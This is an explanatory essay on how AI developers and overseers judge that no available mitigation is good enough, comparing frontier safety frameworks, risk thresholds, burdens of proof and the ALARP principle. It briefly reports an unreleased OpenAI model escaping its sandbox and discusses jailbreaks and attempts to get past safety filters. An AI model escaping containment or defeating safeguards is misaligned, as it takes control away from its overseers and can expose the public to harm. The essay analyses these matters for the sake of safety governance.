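# How AI developers and overseers judge that no available mitigation is good enough

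## What is being judged, and at which points

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have promised to hold a model back if they cannot make it safe enough. Keeping that promise requires someone to conclude that nothing the company could do while still going ahead would reduce the danger to a tolerable level. The promise dates from 2023, and sixteen companies signed a common version of it in May 2024. How to reach that conclusion is much less settled than the promise itself, and OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 have made it a practical question.

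A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones available. Its weights are the very large set of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model or train it further, for instance to remove any caution its developer put in. In reinforcement learning, a common form of training, a model attempts tasks, a scoring process rates the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

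A mitigation is any measure that lowers a risk, from locking down the computers that store a model's weights to letting only vetted laboratories use the model. A safeguard is a mitigation that the developer builds into or around the model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or filtering its answers. Monitoring is a safeguard in which people or programs watch what a model does, and sometimes its written reasoning, so that somebody can step in. In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Liu (2026) says that OpenAI divides its defences into monitoring, which catches worrying behaviour; alignment, which makes harmful or unauthorised actions less likely to begin with; and security, which limits what a system can reach.

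A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets around a model's safeguards. Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a system or its safeguards fail, often by looking for jailbreaks. The developer has to judge the residual risk, which is the risk left once all the mitigations are in place, so a very capable model with strong protections may pass where a weaker model with none would fail.

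### The four decision points

The question arises when a developer decides whether to keep training a model, let its own staff use it (internal deployment), offer it to outsiders as a service, or publish its weights.

A high-risk system can do harm before release if it leaks, if somebody steals it, or if something goes wrong while the developer is using it. The UK government gave this reason for stopping training in *Responsible capability scaling*, a chapter of its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) accounts for this. Under that policy, when Anthropic may train or continue training a powerful model depends on the risks of merely possessing it, and when Anthropic may deploy it depends on the risks of people actively using it.

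*Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gives the example of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. It was published by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, under its earlier name, ARC Evals. The developer of such a model would need to ensure that no user, inside or outside the company, could get that help, and that malicious actors could not steal the weights. Its response should depend on which requirement it could not meet. If it could not control what users got from the model, the developer should not deploy the model, even internally. If it could not secure the weights, it should protect them as well as it could and build no further models with that ability until its security was good enough.

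OpenAI faced the training decision in August 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and, separately, preliminary evidence that an upcoming model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. The pause applied to reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for deployment, according to Liu, and lasted two weeks. Some of the work then resumed, but the largest planned run stayed on hold while OpenAI used smaller runs to observe the models' behaviour and check its safeguards.

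Internal deployment has had less attention, though a model used only inside the company can still do damage, because it can write code and operate the company's systems. Developers do not treat internal deployment uniformly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies' published rules, shows that Google DeepMind's requirements vary with the risk. If a model could greatly speed up AI research, Google DeepMind requires an approved safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) before both large-scale internal deployment and release. For misuse by outsiders, its review rule mentions only external deployment.

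When a developer offers a model as a service, it keeps the weights on machines it controls, and outsiders send in requests. The developer can filter those requests, watch for abuse, cut off a user, or withdraw the model. Under version 2.2 of its policy, which METR excerpts, Anthropic would withdraw a deployed model and replace it with a less capable one if it could not reduce the risk adequately even with interim measures.

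A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up those controls. Copies spread, anyone can retrain them to remove refusals, and the developer cannot recall them if it later discovers a problem. Under OpenAI's framework, releasing an existing model's weights can make its earlier safeguards report inapplicable. The framework also suggests that testers try retraining a model before its weights are released, since attackers will be able to do the same.

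Companies' promises do not cover all of these points equally. Of the twelve policies that METR compared, some of which have since changed, six had conditions for halting both deployment and development. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for halting deployment, which would leave them bound to withhold a dangerous model but free to go on building a stronger one. Magic and NVIDIA had conditions only for halting development, and Cohere had neither. Under the policy of G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, it must restrict deployment if it cannot reach the required level of protection against misuse, and pause further development if it cannot reach the required level of security.

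### Three different verdicts

A developer that finds the residual risk too high may conclude "not yet", "only for some users or uses", or "no available mitigation is good enough". Public statements often don't make clear which one the developer means.

"Not yet" means that the developer expects to supply a missing measure or piece of evidence. OpenAI made a "not yet" judgment about training in September 2026, when it again paused training of its most advanced models. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes the company as saying it would restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards." The same story described OpenAI's withholding of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra as a delay, whereas CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company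 had chosen not to release it.

Allowing deployment "only for some users or uses" makes limited access itself a mitigation. Microsoft lists phased release to trusted users among its measures. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group can find the safeguards inadequate and recommend different deployment conditions, which may be enough for a particular risk.

The claim that no available mitigation is good enough is much stronger. Meta's framework comes close to making it. Meta commits to stopping development if a model would uniquely enable a potentially catastrophic scenario and the risk "cannot be mitigated in the proposed deployment context". That judgment covers only the proposed deployment, so a different plan might still be acceptable.

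The claim has a simple logical form. Fix the activity in question, say a public service, and write *L* for the limit on risk. Let *M* be the set of all combinations of mitigations that the developer could have in place by the decision date and that still leave the service running. Let *R(m)* be the residual risk under a combination *m*. Then:

- the service is acceptable if *R(m)* < *L* for at least one *m* in *M*;
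- nothing available will do if *R(m)* ≥ *L* for every *m* in *M*.

When a red team jailbreaks a model, it gets evidence about only one member of *M*, the protections now in place. Their failure may well justify "not yet", but it does not establish the stronger verdict that no available mitigation is good enough. A different filter, closer monitoring or a narrower set of users might still bring the risk under the limit, and so might a combination of measures that each fail alone. Ten measures that a developer can switch on or off yield 1,023 combinations, excluding the one with everything off, which is more than anyone will test.

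If adding a measure never raises the risk, the developer needs to examine only the strictest combinations that leave the service worth running. If those fail, every weaker combination fails too. Measures can interfere with one another, however, so the assumption does not always hold. People will also disagree about how strict a combination can get before the service is no longer worth running.

The claim that no mitigation is good enough has to mean that no mitigation compatible with continuing the activity is good enough. Not building a model always removes the risk from that model, so if abstaining counted as a mitigation, the claim would never be true. What counts as continuing depends on the decision point. Admitting only vetted users rules out a general release but is compatible with a limited one. A developer could correctly find that no mitigation would make it safe to publish a model's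 weights, and still run the same model as a service.

The judgment also depends on when it is made, because mitigations can improve. If Microsoft meets a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it promises to pause development and deployment until mitigation practices have improved enough to address it. That could take weeks or far longer. METR wrote in 2023 that if a model could cause human extinction or automate AI research, adequate protection might require major advances in basic science, and that a policy might commit the developer to pause indefinitely in the meantime.

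If a developer cannot show that the risk is below the limit, it doesn't follow that the risk is above it, because the developer may not know either way. Whether that uncertainty is reason enough to stop depends on who carries the burden of proof.

### Where the promise comes from

Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, was the first of its kind, and METR's general account of such policies followed a week later. Anthropic credited METR and the researcher Paul Christiano with the underlying idea that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer must have certain protections in place or stop the work. METR thought a good policy should cover the limit of the abilities that current protections can handle, the protections themselves, the tests that give early warning, the response when a model passes the limit, and how outsiders can check that the developer keeps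 its word. Anthropic committed to pausing scaling or delaying new models whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to comply with its own safety procedures. It also acknowledged that complying might take research breakthroughs, since affirmative evidence of a model's safety was "generally not possible today".

METR allowed for an exception in which a developer might, in some scenarios, keep scaling if it judged its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other ways of preventing that danger. The developer would have to tell its employees, board and state authorities plainly that its work was no longer safe.

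Governments took up the idea quickly. Ahead of a summit on AI safety in November 2023, the UK encouraged frontier developers to publish their safety policies. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* lists six that did: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The follow-up summit in Seoul produced a common text, the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the UK and South Korea announced on 21 May 2024 with sixteen signatories. These were Google and the other five companies on that list, plus xAI, IBM, Inflection AI, Cohere, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, G42, Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute. The UK government emphasised that they included firms from China and the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies had joined by December 2025.

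*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in full, has eight numbered paragraphs. Signatories commit to assessing risks throughout a model's life, including before and during training "as appropriate". They must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how they chose them, and give specific examples. If a model reaches a threshold, they may develop or deploy it further only if they assess that the residual risk would stay below that threshold. "In the extreme", they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot apply mitigations that keep the risk below the threshold. The remaining paragraphs mostly cover investment in better methods, internal responsibility, and openness towards governments and the public.

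This undertaking is voluntary and fairly loose. Each company picks its own thresholds, makes its own assessment, and may change its approach as long as it explains the change publicly. The signatories also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. Ten of the original sixteen appear in METR's December 2025 list of companies with published policies; IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai do not.

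The Seoul text also leaves open how a developer would establish that no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold. The developer first has to set the threshold, before it sees any results that might tempt it to change it. Next it has to settle who must prove what, because that determines what happens when tests are inconclusive. It can then decide only after it has tested the safeguards, estimated the remaining risk, and checked whether any alternative would bring that risk below the threshold.

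## Set the level of risk that stops the work

To set a limit on risk, a developer would state how much harm it will accept before it stops, at what probability and over what period. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI, 2026) gives the example of less than a 1% chance of more than $500 million of economic damage in a year. The paper examines the frontier safety frameworks of twelve companies, the published rules by which each handles severe risks from its most capable models. None of the twelve had stated a limit in this form, but most had set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards.

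### Why capability stands in for risk

A capability threshold describes what a model can do before anyone adds safeguards. Risk also depends on who can use the model, how many of those people want to do harm, what else they would need to do it, and how well the safeguards work.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model without safeguards would create a 5% chance of some catastrophe each year, and that the developer will accept only a chance below 1%. If *L* is the limit, *p* is the risk without safeguards, and *s* is the share of that risk the safeguards remove, the developer needs *p*(1 − *s*) < *L*. Its safeguards must therefore remove more than 80% of the risk. The developer can learn from a capability threshold that *p* has become large enough to worry about, but not what *L* is or how much of the risk the safeguards must remove.

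Companies rely on capability because they can test for it before release, whereas nobody can observe the probability of a rare catastrophe that way. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a risk to meet five conditions, including measurability, before the company tracks it closely. For its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers the models of its DeepMind laboratory, Google identified the main paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then set each threshold at the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow one of them.

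Capability thresholds are useful for ruling risk out. A model that lacks the necessary abilities cannot contribute much to a catastrophe whatever its safeguards, so Google treats a model below all its thresholds as acceptable. For a model above a threshold, the company needs a second standard, called the acceptance criterion, to decide how much protection is enough. Work continues only if the risk that remains after safeguards meets this criterion, which is usually the vaguest part of a framework.

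Capability is also an imperfect stand-in for risk because risk can rise while a model stays the same. Attackers may become more skilled, or someone may find a better way to draw out what the model can do. OpenAI therefore treats any single test of a model's ability as a lower bound. Stelling and colleagues gave ten of the twelve companies 10% or less for tracking outside changes such as attackers' skills.

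It has also become harder to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

### Five frameworks compared

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 8 July 2026. The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and version 3.1 of Google's framework both date from April 2026, and the second version of OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. The xAI wording comes from its August 2025 framework, as Stelling and colleagues quote it.

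| Company | Main thresholds | Words that define "enough" | What stops the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with known chemical or biological weapons; standing in for scarce experts on new ones; models placed to commit catastrophic sabotage; automated research | A "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely (a recommendation to the whole industry) | A promised delay only for models past the automated-research threshold, and only in two competitive situations |
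| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | High: no deployment until safeguards suffice. Critical: no further development "until we have specified safeguards" and security controls to a Critical standard |
| Google | "Critical" levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, manipulation and AI research; lower "tracked" levels for some risks | Residual risk at "an acceptable level" | No external deployment until a governance body accepts the residual risk; for AI research, no high-risk internal deployment either. No separate clause on halting development |
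| Meta | "High" and "Critical" contributions to catastrophe through cyberattack, chemical or biological weapons, or loss of control | Risk at the "moderate or lower" level | High: no deployment until safeguards are in place and validated. Critical: no further development until then either |
| xAI, per Stelling and colleagues | Misuse causing more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage | Risks that are not "material and unjustifiable" | xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" |

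Every threshold for misuse needs a baseline, because the danger a model adds depends on what people could do without it. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google compares its models with a world that has no generative AI. For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic suggests a world whose best AI models date from 2023. A fixed baseline keeps the threshold from rising as other AI products improve. Some of the companies do consider those products later, when they judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

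The companies also disagree about how much harm counts as severe. OpenAI's threshold is thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. xAI's figures are at least ten times lower for deaths and at least a hundred times lower for money. Anthropic has in mind new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Google distinguishes "significant" harm from "severe" harm but defines neither.

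Google's acceptance criterion is close to circular, because Google will consider its safeguards adequate if they have reduced the added likelihood of harm "to an acceptable level". It lists what its reviewers may consider, including how well the safeguards work, how widely it will deploy the model and how often people have tried similar misuse, but does not weight these factors. It says that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis, and that mitigations should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation".

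A failed test of Google's safeguards against misuse would not stop training either, because Google requires those safeguards only for external deployment. Continued development depends on the security of the model's weights, for which Google recommends levels from a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. It may accept less than the recommended level if it judges its security adequate on other grounds, or if it thinks the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. The framework therefore only implies that development could be halted, and Google has several ways to avoid a halt.

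Meta used to promise to stop developing a model that reached its Critical risk level. In April 2026 it changed the prescribed response at that level from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and at the High level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". It also changed the main trigger from whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario to whether it would "substantially contribute" to one, meaning that it is a material factor. More models should therefore reach the thresholds, and the response to those that do is less absolute.

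I would not call the new rule empty, because development still has to wait until the safeguards work.

Meta will continue only once its safeguards are "defined, implemented and validated" and have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. One of the two routes to the Critical level still applies only where no mitigation would be enough for the proposed deployment, so a model that reaches Critical that way cannot be deployed as planned. Oddly, at the Critical level Meta promises to protect the weights only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", though it does not qualify its promise this way at the less dangerous High level.

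### When OpenAI's halt would end

OpenAI has the most direct halt clause of the five. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The prescribed response is to halt further development "until we have specified safeguards".

To have a safeguard, a developer has to specify it, build it, and show that it works. Meta's wording covers the last two stages. Under a literal reading of OpenAI's wording, its halt would end once the company had written down what a Critical standard requires.

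Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI says that Critical models need safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risks during development. The more sensible reading of the two passages together is that development stops while no standard exists, and may resume only with safeguards that are good enough. On that reading, having a standard does not settle whether the safeguards are adequate. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on that question, which then goes to OpenAI's leadership, who can accept "any residual risks".

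The clause's one real advantage is that it depends on a fact, whether a written standard exists, which outsiders could check if OpenAI published the standard. Version 2 contains no such standard. Its examples of safeguards are for the High level, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. OpenAI did not say how long a halt should last if nobody knew how to write the standard, or whether it had to publish the standard before resuming work. These questions became pressing in August 2026, when OpenAI paused training partly because of preliminary evidence that a model might reach the Critical level.

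### Anthropic's wording before and after version 3.0

Anthropic's 2023 policy made further scaling depend on the company's ability to follow its own safety procedures. Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The test of adequacy was fairly specific for this kind of document. According to Stelling and colleagues, who scored version 2.2, attackers with realistic access and resources had to be "highly unlikely" to consistently extract information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. If Anthropic fell short, it would pause the training of more capable models and, as a last resort, withdraw those already deployed.

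Version 3.0, from February 2026, separated what the industry should do from what Anthropic will do. The current text recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic writes of its own conduct, "We expect to continuously meet the criteria" for known chemical and biological weapons, but says it cannot guarantee this. It also writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the recommendations as a whole, and attributes this to a collective action problem among developers.

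Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay both concern "highly capable" models, its term for those past its threshold for automated AI research. It will delay if it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet make the strong argument. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's own protections are weaker than theirs. A model that could help someone make a known biological weapon, but could not automate AI research, would trigger neither promise. Anthropic does plan to keep its protections against that threat at least as strong as they are now. It clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

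Under the old policy, Anthropic's leaders had to decide whether the safeguards were adequate. Now they have to decide whether the benefits justify the risks, and Anthropic explains its view in a risk report every three to six months. A company could conclude that the benefits justify the risks even while conceding that the risk is high, and Anthropic commits to acknowledging significant absolute risks where it sees them. Outsiders may well learn more from these reports than they did from the old policy, but the reports do not set a fixed level of risk that would stop the work.

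### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, which they derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs the process, and these four areas count equally. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% if it meets the highest standard. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored governance, another scored the other three areas, and two more checked the results for consistency.

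Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. On the policy of halting when safeguards fall short, the highest score was 50%, which four companies reached:

- OpenAI promised to halt development at Critical levels but did not say whether it would withdraw deployed models.
- Anthropic promised to pause training but used weaker language about deployment.
- Meta promised to stop, but only for a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario.
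- xAI said that it "may" shut a system down.

The other eight companies scored 25% or less. xAI scored as high for a heavily hedged sentence as OpenAI did for an instruction to halt, which suggests that the scale is too coarse to distinguish promises of quite different strength.

Two of the four top scores are also based on wording that has since changed. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic's third version, which appeared after they had finished scoring, removed its unilateral pause commitments. Two months later, Meta replaced its promise to stop. No company scored above 10% for stating numerical standards that its safeguards against misuse must meet, but Meta has since published some, so it would probably score higher on this today.

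Companies scored even lower on defining how much risk they would accept. None reached 25%, and most scored below 10%. Only Meta, OpenAI and xAI scored notably higher than the rest. None of the companies described a process for deciding how much risk to accept.

These scores rate documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that scoring involves judgment, and that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third. They put Meta one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind, but the winter 2025 AI Safety Index, a broader assessment by the Future of Life Institute with 33 indicators in six areas, placed Google DeepMind higher. They attribute the difference to their focus on written commitments, since broader assessments also count safety research and documentation of individual models.

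### Vague words and precise numbers

Critics can object that a company can never fail a test that uses words like "acceptable" and "sufficiently", because the company chooses the word, interprets it and applies it to its own model. Stelling and colleagues make a version of this objection, writing that companies do not specify what would satisfy or violate their standards.

The objection goes too far as a claim about what companies do. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 under a framework whose central test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk. A company can stop work under vague criteria when the people applying them are worried enough. The problem arises when a company carries on, because outsiders then have no way to show that its own rules required it to stop.

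Companies say the science does not support setting a more exact level of risk. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in much detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which mitigations will be needed. A number chosen under those conditions might look rigorous but measure the wrong thing. The strength of this argument depends on the kind of number, and the frameworks contain enough examples to compare.

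xAI's figures of 100 deaths and $1 billion are easy to understand, but they do not work as a limit. They describe the size of a harm without giving a probability. If xAI had to stop whenever the chance of such a harm was above zero, it could hardly release any capable model, and if no chance is too high, the figures stop nothing. A company could discover that it had exceeded them only after the disaster. OpenAI's definition of severe harm has the same gap.

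Test scores avoid that problem, because a developer can measure them before release. Meta gives example thresholds for BioTIER, a test of whether a model refuses requests for information that could support biological weapons. To deploy a model externally, Meta would require it to refuse or respond safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time against each of a typical set of adversarial attacks. Meta says it may raise these thresholds where the risk is greater.

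A model that scored 70% would clearly fail, but it is harder to say what a pass would mean. A jailbreak that drew unsafe answers to 60% of the questions would leave the model within Meta's limit. If each new attempt had an independent 40% chance of being refused, someone who tried three times would be refused every time in only 6.4% of cases. Real attempts are not independent, and one unsafe answer is far from enough to build a weapon, so this arithmetic does not show that the limit is too lax. It does show that an 80% refusal rate is not the same as removing 80% of the risk. Meta has published neither an estimate of the risk without safeguards nor a limit on the risk that remains with them, so outsiders cannot work out whether 80% is enough.

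Meta's figures for loss of control are looser still. It asks for at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test called Agent Misalignment. If the second figure is the share of cases in which a model misbehaves, a model could misbehave half the time and still pass. Meta calls both figures illustrative and says the results will inform a "holistic assessment", so it is unclear whether failing either test would stop the work.

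Anthropic's experience supports both sides of the argument. Its first policy required evaluations every three months, and Anthropic reported in October 2024 that it had once finished them three days late. The lapse was trivial, but the company could identify and disclose it because the rule contained a number. The same policy also set a precise safety margin, equivalent to a sixfold increase in a model's scale, but Anthropic found that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish that margin and that its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence.

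The threshold for automated AI research has been awkward in another way: its number was clear, but people could disagree about what it was supposed to measure. Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if AI appears to have doubled the rate of AI progress. In the company's example, if progress normally multiplies effective scale by 9 in a year, doubling the rate would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81. Anthropic still had to revise the definition in April and again in July 2026. The July revision dealt with a case in which AI tools greatly speed up research while other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays constant. Anthropic decided that this would not count as crossing the threshold.

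On balance, the reply about false precision is a good reason not to treat a test score as a measurement of safety, but a weaker reason to have no numbers. A developer can set a threshold score and hold back any model that fails to meet it until someone has explained the result, without claiming that a model that meets it is safe. A rough limit on risk can be useful in the same way. A developer that accepts less than a 1% chance of a given disaster may be unable to tell 0.5% from 0.8%, but it should still stop if its own experts put the chance at 10%.

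A numerical threshold stops work only if the developer keeps to it. An early draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues report that its model Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattack. The final version, published in August 2025, left them out.

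## Decide who must prove what, and how strongly

Tests often leave a developer unsure whether a model is dangerous. What happens then depends on who has the burden of proof, meaning who must supply the evidence or have the decision go against them. A developer will carry on after an inconclusive test if its default is to proceed unless somebody shows the model to be unsafe, but it will halt if its default is to stop unless somebody shows the model to be safe.

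Proceeding by default gives a developer little reason to test thoroughly, because work can continue as long as nobody finds evidence of danger. Managers slid into this rule before the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger, when engineers found that they had to prove the launch unsafe. The drawback of stopping by default is that a developer may hold back a harmless model only because nobody knows how to prove it harmless. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) accepts that drawback. It recommends that the technical teams on a single, centralised project to build very advanced AI convince the project's board that the system is safe before passing each of a series of set points, and it concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary.

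### How much proof the stakes require

The strength of the proof should depend on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let *p* be the chance that proceeding would cause the harm. Say that stopping a harmless model costs 1 unit, that proceeding with a harmful one costs 99, and that correct decisions cost nothing. Then:

- the expected cost of proceeding is 99*p*;
- the expected cost of stopping is 1 − *p*.

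Proceeding has the lower expected loss only if 99*p* < 1 − *p*, so *p* must be below 1%. More generally, if wrongly proceeding is *H* times as bad as wrongly stopping, *p* must be below 1/(1 + *H*). That limit is 50% when the two mistakes are equally bad, and 0.1% when wrongly proceeding is 999 times as bad.

A clean test result may fall well short of the required standard of proof. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is dangerous. The model then passes a test that catches 90% of dangerous models and never flags a safe one. The chance that the model is dangerous falls to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.80), or about 2.4%, which is still too high if the limit is 1%. For a pass to be enough, the test would have to catch about 96% of dangerous models.

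Two founding papers on AI safety cases give example limits on risk. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) uses a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the period in which a system operates. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. For a system that operates for a year, the second limit is 10,000 times lower, although both papers are concerned with disasters of roughly similar size. Both limits are only illustrations, but *Safety Cases* does recommend setting lower probability limits for worse outcomes, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does in its risk matrix.

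The evidence required also depends on how long the stop lasts. A two-week pause is far less disruptive than abandoning a model, so weaker evidence of danger can justify it.

The standard of proof a developer sets also depends on whose losses it counts. The company would bear much of the loss from stopping, but the public would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe, so a company that considers only its own losses will demand too little proof that continuing is safe. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) makes the related objection that developers who judge their own mitigations decide for everyone else which risks are tolerable.

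### "Cannot rule out" and Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it required evidence that a model did not need stronger protections, rather than evidence that it did. Its AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, were increasingly strict sets of protections. According to *Activating ASL3 Protections*, a model needed the next level if it had reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that it was sufficiently far below one.

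The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had judged an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below it. The company reports in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that Opus 4 did clearly better on some tasks that stand in for weapons work, including acquiring viruses, and that its behaviour in sessions with expert red-teamers was more concerning. Some outside testers said it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. A related model, Claude Sonnet 4, improved less and did not approach the threshold.

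None of this established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Anthropic was still investigating when it released the model, and said a model's status takes longer to determine the closer the model is to the threshold. It therefore adopted the ASL-3 protections as a precaution. These included filters that check requests and answers in real time, at first only for biological weapons, and more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later found the model was below the threshold.

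Anthropic also said it had ruled out the need for the stricter ASL-4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but that its current policy contained no public definition. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. A Future of Life Institute table of 2025 frameworks shows that Anthropic did have a higher capability threshold to compare the model with, but outsiders could not see which protections Anthropic had decided it did not need.

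Anthropic could apply the "cannot rule out" standard here with fairly little disruption. The filters needed only moderate extra computing power and blocked some legitimate requests, and the model still went on sale. On the expected-cost reasoning, a modest chance of danger easily justifies a precaution with such small drawbacks. The standard is harder to keep when a mere possibility of danger means stopping work altogether, as it did for OpenAI in August 2026.

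### Whether safeguards face the same standard

Anthropic's policy also required the company to show that its safeguards were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic therefore had the burden of proof for safeguards as well as for capability, but it set itself a lower standard of proof for safeguards. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), it interpreted the policy as requiring it to identify the most likely paths to a weapon and put "significant obstacles" in the way. It rejected stricter readings that would have required it to block unlikely paths too, or to make the safeguards 100% effective. It argued that these would impose disproportionate burdens, and that the policy already allowed for challenges to the defences by providing for monitoring and quick repairs. It set no numerical target because it thought nobody could quantify the risk from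 solid real-world statistics.

If Anthropic had held the safeguards to the standard it used for capability, it would have had to rule out their failure, which it did not claim to have done. The main worry was universal jailbreaks, each a single way of prompting that defeats a model's safeguards across most harmful requests. Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks of this kind to be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. It had run a public challenge on an earlier version of the filters, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, only four got answers to all eight, and each needed an estimated 33 hours or more.

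Requiring safeguards to be perfect would amount to a ban, because no developer could prove that a filter will never fail. It may also be unnecessary. Anthropic argued that an attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak it fixed within days would be of limited use, and that most jailbreaks made the answers worse. This is plausible, but much of it depends on an attacker needing sustained help. Anthropic acknowledged that a short exchange might be enough to produce a useful plan, and that it had no confident view of how likely that was.

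A standard between "significant obstacles" and perfection would require stronger proof about safeguards when a developer is less able to rule out dangerous capability. Suppose a developer accepts a 1% chance of catastrophe and thinks there is a 50% chance that its model could cause one if the safeguards failed. The chance that they fail can then be at most 2%. If the developer becomes certain that the model is capable enough, the limit falls to 1%. Showing that safeguards pose "significant obstacles" doesn't establish whether their chance of failure is 2% or 20%, but researchers have since built a safety case for misuse safeguards that includes a numerical estimate of risk.

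### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety regulators have a more developed rule for deciding when protection is enough. They consider some risks too high for any ordinary benefit to justify, and the operator must reduce such a risk or stop the activity. Below that level, the operator may continue but must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. It may stop adding protections only when the next one would cost grossly more than the risk reduction is worth. For the lowest risks, regulators usually ask for little beyond good practice.

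The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a compensation claim that the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every underground travelling road secure. According to a summary by the legal charity CASCAIDr (2017), an owner who breached this duty could escape liability only by proving that it had not been reasonably practicable to avoid the breach. In *ALARP "at a glance"*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, quotes the court's reasoning that "reasonably practicable" was narrower than "physically possible". The owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and could meet the burden of proof by showing a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

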